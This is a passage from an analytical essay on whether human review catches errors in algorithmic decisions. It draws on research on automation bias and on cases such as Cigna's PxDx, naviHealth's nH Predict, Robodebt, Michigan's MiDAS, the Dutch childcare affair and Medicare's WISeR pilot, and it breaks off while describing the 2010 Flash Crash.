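The evidence on judges is more mixed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, again relying on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random choice. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They made more use of relevant information that it lacked and were less likely to overreact to a striking detail.

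In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see an algorithm's risk assessment. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) found that seeing the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them less accurate. One county's result can't overturn the other study, but it suggests that whether people or algorithms judge better depends on the court, the algorithm and the person.

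*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options, and the gains in tasks where they created something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own.

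Wilson and colleagues go further than their finding when they infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose an AI's accuracy rises from 80 percent to 95, and the accuracy of the AI and its reviewer together rises from 82 to 90. The reviewer now lowers accuracy instead of raising it, but the decisions are still better than before. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a reviewer stops the occasional disastrous mistake, which is the main reason many deployers want one. A reviewer who lowers accuracy slightly might still be worth having if she prevents one such mistake.

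### Reviewing an answer that sounds right

Most of those experiments used systems that gave a score or a label. A language model also produces an explanation, which can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on every case, while the researchers planted errors in the other group's advice on three cases. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but some evidently followed it when it was wrong, despite their training.

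Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, call a more extreme version of this "cognitive surrender". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes their definition, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them how they were doing, but their accuracy still fell when the chatbot was wrong.

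The participants were solving puzzles for a few dollars, so they had less reason to be careful than a doctor or a benefits officer, and nobody had asked them to review anything. The result is still worrying because checking the answers took only a little arithmetic, and people who could have done it often didn't.

### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

An investigation by the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum shows how little a review can involve. It examined PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for certain tests and treatments. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for refusal and sends it to a Cigna doctor, who signs the refusal.

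Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said 50 claims took 10 seconds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

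PxDx made it worthwhile to refuse small claims. An ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014, before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it would previously have paid, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. In another document, it estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

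Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test because it said the test was not medically necessary. The test had found the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor overturned it seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had evidently looked at the records, so a slower review didn't catch the error either.

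Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that no one loses care, since the review comes after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

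Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. He let some of the patients proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. According to Courthouse News, he did so because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people.

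The judge allowed part of the case to continue but did not decide whether the patients were right. The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from documents that journalists saw, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. If the figure is correct, the doctors could not have judged individual cases. But we can't tell from it how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, because even a crude list may be right most of the time.

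### Frances Walter and the 1 percent target

Staff at naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for insurers, had much more evidence about their patients but, according to former employees, little freedom to act on it.

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and predicts how long they will need to stay in a nursing home. In 2019, it predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Ross and Herman (2023), journalists at the health news outlet STAT, report that her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. A naviHealth medical director had cited the prediction two days before the insurer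 refused to keep paying.

More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed Walter thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and gone onto Medicaid. The ruling doesn't establish how often nH Predict was wrong about other people.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 the company gave its case managers a target of keeping patients' total days in nursing homes within 3 percent of the forecast. In 2023 it tightened this to less than 1 percent. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 17 days, their combined stays could exceed the forecast by less than five days unless some left early, and a single case of pneumonia could use that up.

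Case managers could recommend a longer stay, but a naviHealth doctor made the final decision. In 2021 staff complained that doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor told them that one of these doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the target.

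If these accounts are accurate, people noticed when the forecasts were wrong. The review failed because the company discouraged them from saying so, and because the doctor with the authority to act might not have read what they wrote. Several former employees thought the software was useful and blamed how the company used it.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors make the decisions to refuse care, based on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. NaviHealth said the 1 percent target was one measure among several and that it did not apply the target to individual patients. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth still says the algorithm was not used to make coverage decisions.

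In November 2023 patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors and required employees to follow it or be fired. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two survived because UnitedHealth's insurance documents promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the court can decide whether it kept that promise without applying Medicare's rules. At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. UnitedHealth denied in court that it used nH Predict at all, which went further than its public statements.

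In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the software works and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, according to the National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that by late September the case was moving towards a decision on whether the families could sue on behalf of everyone affected. The newsletter also traces the "90 percent error rate" that circulates online to the lawsuit. This is the alleged share of appealed refusals that patients won, so it isn't an error rate.

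The US health department's inspector general provides stronger evidence about naviHealth's reviews. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth refused 14 percent of requests for admission to a nursing facility in June 2024, and that insurers reversed 97 percent of the refusals that patients appealed. The report covers admissions, not the length of stays, and does not mention nH Predict. But such a high reversal rate makes it hard to believe that the first review was working well.

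### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the experiment with online workers, later examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. The policies may therefore do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it. If the system fails, the agency can blame that person, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

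In January 2026, Medicare began using private companies' AI in six American states to help decide whether to pay for certain treatments. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the agency in charge says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the programme refuses too many requests, and has sued for records about its safeguards and performance. The agency's assurance doesn't show how many of the AI's errors those clinicians catch, which Green would have wanted to know before the programme began.

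Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public scrutiny. He does not conclude that agencies should keep the algorithms and remove the reviewers. Many existing arrangements would fail his test. One could object that an agency that can't yet prove its reviewers are effective may still do better with them than without them, as the example of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County suggests. Green's argument is strongest when the promise of review persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected.

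### Designing a better review

Gaube and colleagues respond to this pessimism by arguing that oversight fails when organisations design it badly. They distinguish people who correct individual outputs from those who look for patterns across many cases and those who enforce legal duties. A doctor may not question one refused nerve test, but an analyst who sees 17,800 new refusals a year has a reason to investigate. Organisations can therefore improve review without asking reviewers to read faster.

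Faas and colleagues say a reviewer needs self-control and the motivation to do the job properly, as well as knowledge and power. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors had the power to stop a refusal but lacked the knowledge to judge it, while naviHealth's case managers had the knowledge but could not stop a refusal. A better screen would not have given the case managers that power.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people accepted an AI's wrong advice less often when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it, or had to wait for it. Participants liked these versions least. A benefits agency could ask its officers to record their own decision before they see the score, but each case would take as long as it did without the software.

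Reid and colleagues suggest testing supervisors of AI agents with planted errors. Airports already test their staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Planted errors also make real ones seem less unusual, which should help because people overlook what they rarely see. Reducing the number of permission requests may also help. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its staff saw 84 percent fewer of them when Claude Code worked in a "sandbox", a closed-off area where it could not reach other files or unapproved websites. People could then give the remaining requests more attention, though the report did not measure whether they did.

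The most impressive evidence that good design helps comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software highlighted suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read each of the highest-risk mammograms, and one read each of the others. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers than those in the ordinary screening group, with 44 percent fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms.

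MASAI avoided several of the problems at Cigna and naviHealth. The radiologists saw the same images as the software, were trained to interpret them, and had no target for agreeing with the software. The hospitals could also learn later which women had cancer. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show which of these features mattered most.

### When review adds protection

The value of a reviewer depends on how good the machine already is. Suppose she reviews 10,000 decisions, corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 1 percent of the right ones:

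| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 690 |
| 5 percent | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

The same reviewer prevents hundreds of errors when the machine is mediocre but raises the total by 59 when it is good. She prevents as many errors as she introduces when the machine is wrong about 2.4 percent of the time. With the good machine, the increase would probably be larger in practice than the table shows, because she would catch a smaller share of the machine's errors as they became rarer.

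She can still reduce the good machine's errors if she sees only the doubtful cases. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are doubtful and contain 60 of the 100 errors. She corrects 24 of them and adds about 9, leaving 85 errors in total. This depends on the machine, or another check, being able to pick out the doubtful cases. She would never see the errors that the machine makes confidently.

The table also gives all errors equal weight. If a reviewer can only reverse refusals, every error she adds is a wrongful grant. An agency that considers wrongful grants less harmful than wrongful refusals may want her even if she adds more errors than she corrects. The same is true of a person who must approve the deletion of a database, since she may cause some unnecessary delays but prevent an irreparable loss.

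Giving reviewers information that the machine doesn't have seems to help more than further training or stern warnings. The staff in Allegheny County and the few judges who beat the algorithm had such information, but the online workers did not. It will matter more as AI systems become better than their reviewers at weighing the same evidence, because a second opinion on that evidence will be less useful. A reviewer can still telephone a claimant or read a nurse's latest notes. In Frances Walter's case, those notes recorded that she could not dress herself, and a reviewer who read them and was free to act on them would have had good reason to keep paying for her care.

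## What caused the large wrongful-denial failures?

When an automated system refuses thousands of entitled people, the fault may lie in the software, in the rule that officials gave it, or in the law behind the rule. If people applying the same rule by hand would have caused just as much harm, automation added little to it. The software was also not the main problem if the harm would have disappeared under a sound rule. Usually nobody can test this, but Michigan's records allow a rough version of the first comparison, and a state government in India let researchers run a proper experiment.

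### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia calculates many benefits from a person's earnings in each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government looked for past overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the person couldn't explain why, software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

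Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a full-time job during the first half of the tax year, then leaves and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefits, although she reported everything correctly. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme, explains that the method assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and many people without standard full-time jobs.

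A false debt is a wrongful denial made after payment, because the government takes back money the person was entitled to. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors.

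Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask an employer for missing figures. By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 cases a week, and recipients had to find payslips that might be several years old. If staff had applied averaging by hand at the old pace, the method would have been just as unlawful, but they would have completed only about 80,000 cases in four years. Automation therefore explains most of Robodebt's scale but not the mistake itself.

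Officials also had plenty of time to stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. A summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019. Tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual appeals during those years, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

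barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog, quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission referred key figures for possible civil and criminal action in a chapter that it kept sealed, as The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports.

Victims have waited much longer for compensation. They shared about A$112 million in 2022, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new payment averages about A$3,800 each. People who choose an individual assessment instead of a fixed sum won't start to receive money until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is 13 years after the scheme began.

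### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

Michigan had already made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that a 2011 law cut the maximum payment period from 26 weeks to 20 and funded fraud-detection software. Three private companies developed the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. From October 2013, it identified suspected fraud, made many of the findings on its own and assessed the penalties. According to an account filed with the Maryland General Assembly, the penalty was 400 percent of the alleged fraud, the highest in the country. Someone accused of wrongly claiming $3,000 would owe that sum plus a $12,000 penalty.

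The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone. The agency reversed 44 percent of the other 22,589, which came from cases the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. At that lower rate, the agency would have reversed about 16,500 fewer of the computer-only findings.

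The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. If it sent them the cases with the strongest evidence of fraud, their reversal rate would have been lower even if they had never questioned the computer. A 44 percent reversal rate is also terrible for a process that includes a human investigator.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain these failures. By then the agency had rechecked 14,454 cases that had involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 percent of the reversals, staff had made the same mistake as the computer by applying its rule, which averaged a person's wages over a whole three-month quarter and so counted them as working in weeks when they reported no pay. That mistake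 accounts for the reversal of about a third of all the staff-handled cases rechecked.

A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most reversed cases, the claimant had received too much but had not meant to deceive anyone. Such a claimant might still have to repay the $3,000, but not pay the $12,000 penalty. The 93 percent figure often cited for MiDAS comes from the first, partial review, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The 85 percent figure is better because it comes from the completed review.

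Automation also introduced faults. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that the system failed to import data properly, so it often accused people without all the information it needed. Many claimants also didn't learn of the accusation in time, because the agency put its questions in online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. The agency could treat their silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, causing people to miss their deadline to appeal.

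Lawyers for the unemployed noticed the problem when appeals against fraud findings rose sharply. The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. It had little financial reason to hurry. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the fund holding its penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The state moved the agency's director to "special projects" in January 2017, according to the Associated Press (2017), and began refunding $20.8 million that summer. Victims waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

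### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials handled many of the childcare benefit cases themselves and still ruined families. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance, and parents had to cover part of the cost of childcare. If a parent couldn't prove she had paid her full share, the authority demanded back the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €300 of her own payments might owe all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

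From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning risk model to select applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials who received high-scoring applications got no explanation of the score. Officials therefore had reason to be suspicious but no particular fact to check, and a small gap in the paperwork was enough to justify a huge repayment demand.

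Officials could do the same without the model. In 2014 they suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to families who used it. The Dutch National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that they had treated 232 of those families far too harshly. A lawyer for some of the parents, two journalists and a few members of parliament then exposed the wider pattern. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, tax officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. An early estimate was that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, but the state has since recognised many more as victims.

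The law caused more of the harm than the model, which helped determine which parents were affected. Under a proportionate law, a missing €300 would have cost a parent closer to €300, even though the model would still have singled out foreigners. If the authority had instead chosen parents for checking at random, foreign parents would have had a fairer chance of escaping, but the law would still have bankrupted people over small mistakes. Extra human review would have achieved little while the courts told officials that they had no room for leniency.

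### A randomised test in Jharkhand

All these comparisons rely on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) could measure this in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India where private dealers distribute subsidised grain and some divert part of it to the open market. In 2016 the state began requiring a fingerprint match before a dealer could hand over a household's ration. The check relied on Aadhaar, India's national identity system, so a household had to link an Aadhaar number to its ration card.

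The researchers randomly chose in which of 132 areas the state would introduce the machines first. Around 15 million people in the study region were entitled to rations. The researchers then surveyed households in both groups and compared what those households had received with what the government had sent.

The fingerprint check by itself did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing, because dealers had mostly cheated by giving real customers less than their due, and the check confirmed customers' identities without measuring how much grain they received. The average household received about as much as before but spent slightly more time and money to get it. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number before the change received about 10 percent less.

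Because the areas that got the machines were chosen at random, that loss is hard to explain by anything except the new requirement. Even when the readers worked properly, an unlinked household could fail the check despite having a genuine ration card and a dealer who had known the family for years. Officials could have kept a manual alternative for such households, so the state's choice of rule mattered as much as the technology.

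In 2017 the state also began using the machines' transaction records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent him that much less. Leakage fell substantially, but people also received smaller rations, because dealers who had already sold the missing stock passed part of the shortage on to their customers. This stage was not randomised, so the evidence for its effects is weaker. Over the reforms as a whole, Muralidharan and colleagues found that corruption fell and that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

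"At some point" may mean a single month, so the study doesn't imply that this many people lost their rations for good. It is still the strongest causal evidence that an automatic check can cut off entitled people without reducing abuse. However, the check simply matched records, which involved no judgement that a more capable AI could improve.

### What the Veterans Affairs figures can show

The US Department of Veterans Affairs case has the opposite problem, with large numbers but no comparison group. In December 2021, the department introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers and summarises medical records and judges whether a claim is ready for a human rater or the veteran needs another examination first. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that employees said the tool's mistakes can lead to benefits being delayed or denied.

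The department is legally obliged to help veterans gather evidence, and it counts each failure to do so as an error. That count rose from about 66,000 in fiscal 2021 to over 329,000 in 2026. But KSL reported from the same investigation that the department finds these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision. The department's press secretary said the number of refusals going to a higher-level review had quadrupled since 2020. A fourfold increase in challenges would by itself raise the count from 66,000 to about 264,000, which is most of the rise.

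The growth in review requests doesn't fully explain the increase in decisions sent back. Higher-level reviewers sent back about 23 percent of the decisions they examined in 2021 and 35 percent in 2026, and that share should not rise merely because more people ask for a review. Either decision-making got worse, or the veterans who asked for reviews had stronger cases than before. The department did not respond when reporters asked about the two percentages.

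A senior official instead told Congress that accuracy was close to 94 percent, the highest in two years. That figure covers approvals as well as refusals, so the error rate among refusals could still be high. Suppose the department makes 60 approvals and 40 refusals, and all six of its errors are refusals. It would be 94 percent accurate overall but wrong in 15 percent of its refusals.

Even a real decline in quality would not prove that the tool caused it. The department doesn't separate machine errors from human ones. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns* reports a congresswoman's complaint that the department has cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. Those cuts might have contributed recently, but the count had risen every year before then. A 2022 law also widened eligibility for veterans exposed to toxic substances and brought in many new and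 complicated claims.

Individual cases offer more direct evidence. In 2025 an appeals judge found significant differences between an automated summary and a veteran's service records. The department had denied his asthma claim without giving him an asthma examination. The case shows that the tool can omit important information and that a human rater can miss the omission, as research on automation bias would predict, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

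The department could find out by comparing how error rates changed across medical conditions and offices, since it introduced the tool for some before others. Wu and Meyer made a similar comparison of Indiana's counties. Analysts would need to examine a random sample of all decisions, including unchallenged ones. The department plans to use the tool on 90 percent of claims by the end of 2027, which would leave few claims processed without it for comparison.

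Automation at the department also makes mistakes in claimants' favour. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a separate system that applies coded rules to claims from veterans' survivors. The department's inspector general found that the system had wrongly approved at least $2.7 million in a year. The inspector general found no wrongful refusals but warned that there might be some.

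### Paying contractors for refusals

Medicare's AI pilot in six states, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), differs from the other cases because the government has written down exactly what the reviewers earn from a refusal. Since January 2026, doctors in those states have had to either ask private companies for approval before giving certain treatments or accept a review before Medicare pays.

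CMS, the government agency that runs Medicare, had a reasonable case for trying this. It noted in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) that some private insurers could approve requests almost instantly when the criteria were clear. The companies must have a clinician review every refusal on medical grounds. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

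CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each refusal that stands:

payment = average Medicare spending on the treatment × (1 − share of claims Medicare already refused) × 25 percent × quality multiplier

Suppose Medicare spends $2,000 on average for a treatment and was already refusing 10 percent of claims for it. That leaves $1,800. A company with a good quality score earns a quarter of that, $450, for a refusal and nothing for an approval. The lowest quality multiplier is 90 percent, so a company with a very poor score still earns $405 for a refusal.

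The quality penalty is therefore weak. A company could fall from the best score to the worst and still earn more if its lasting refusals rose by more than about 11 percent. CMS also takes back the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, makes the company cover the cost of processing resubmissions, and can withhold pay or end the contract. Taking back payments works only when somebody contests the refusal, but doctors have reason to do so because their own income is at stake and resubmitting a request is easier than going to an appeal hearing. By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of Senate proceedings. These contractors therefore gain nothing by refusing.

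An incentive to refuse doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. In September 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation released about 1,000 pages of records it had obtained through its lawsuit. They show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports, from a later release of documents, that CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". But neither set of documents shows how many of the refused patients met Medicare's criteria.

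The records are much clearer about delay. The companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in early February, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters by late that month. CMS also demanded a corrective plan from Virtix over its missed deadlines, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that they used to complete in about two.

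The harm in Ohio came from officials requiring people to ask permission from an office that wasn't ready to reply, not from a harsh algorithm. A month before the launch, the contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS refused to postpone the start. In March, doctors were still describing patients who cried in pain while they waited for an answer.

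In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health says its technology only automates approvals and never refuses care, which should reduce wrongful denials. Even so, officials there estimated that just 62 percent of requests were approved on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Some of the other 38 percent may have lacked a document or been for useless treatment. But having a person make the refusal doesn't help a patient much if they still have to wait for a second attempt.

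HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, use of epidural steroid injections in the six states fell by 15.0 percent relative to the rest of the country, and use of the other treatments fell by 19.5 percent. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Both are plausible, since CMS chose these treatments because it suspected overuse. To find out, someone independent would have to review a random sample of the refusals and trace patients whose doctors never requested authorization.

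### What automation added

| Case | Rule or model | Did a person examine each case first? | Known scale | What automation mainly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income averaged over fortnights | Usually not | About 433,000 people with false debts | Volume, and a burden of proof on recipients |
| MiDAS | Mismatched records and averaged wages | In about a third of the cases reviewed | 43,928 fraud findings reversed | Volume, missing data and missed chances to object |
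| Dutch childcare benefits | All-or-nothing repayment, with a risk model to select cases | Often, but with little discretion | More than 26,000 parents | Biased selection of whom to check |
| Jharkhand rations | Fingerprint match to a linked identity number | No | 1.5 to 2 million people lost access at some point | A condition that some entitled households could not meet |
| Veterans Affairs | Automated search and summary of records | Yes, with the summary as a guide | Over 329,000 recorded errors in 2026, cause disputed | Possibly missed evidence |
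| WISeR | AI-assisted review of treatment requests | Yes, for refusals on medical grounds | Over 20,000 refusals by two companies in three months, number wrongful unknown | Unclear so far |

The clearest thing automation added was volume. Australia and Michigan used a calculation method that would have been wrong on paper too, but no government would have hired enough clerks to apply it to so many people. When each debt takes an investigator hours, an agency has a reason to drop the doubtful ones, and that reason disappears when a computer does the work. Cigna's executives discovered the same thing about small medical claims.

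Speed mattered less than we would expect from Wiener's argument. The software issued debts quickly, but the schemes continued for years after people began to complain, and the officials in charge of Robodebt had enough time to understand it. The most damaging delays were in admitting the mistake and paying people back.

Automation also took away chances to object before the harm occurred. Some Michigan claimants never saw the questions they were supposed to answer, and Australians who had thrown away their payslips could not disprove an income figure based on averages. Clerks also send letters to old addresses, but a clerk who telephones an employer or notices a returned envelope may learn that something is wrong. The agencies running these schemes had removed that step.

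It is harder to prove that governments use automation as an excuse. Osman and colleagues argue that it lets them cut costs while presenting their refusals as rational, and change who qualifies without the public comment that a new written regulation would require. The Nebraska minutes they obtained fit this account. The Dutch case fits it less well, because politicians there had openly demanded a crackdown on fraud and wrote its severity into law.

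In 2018, Missouri published a draft of the algorithm that would decide who received Medicaid-funded home care. Lawyers, care providers and researchers audited the draft before the state used it, and projected that it would cut off more than half of the people then receiving care. The state revised the algorithm and removed far fewer people, but some who had depended on the care for years still lost it.

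## Can fast errors be stopped and undone in time?

Officials had years to stop the benefit schemes, but trading software and AI agents can do serious damage within minutes or seconds. The harm depends largely on which safeguards engineers built beforehand and whether anyone can reverse the effects.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated what followed and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the trade publication FOW summarises in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

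The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The fund had used both people and software for a similar earlier trade, which took five hours. This one took about 20 minutes, on a day when investors were already worried about European debt. Orders to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. The fund's algorithm reacted to the higher volume by selling faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a rule to sell 9 percent of volume raises sales from 900 contracts a minute to 4,500, even if the extra volume comes from the same few contracts changing hands.

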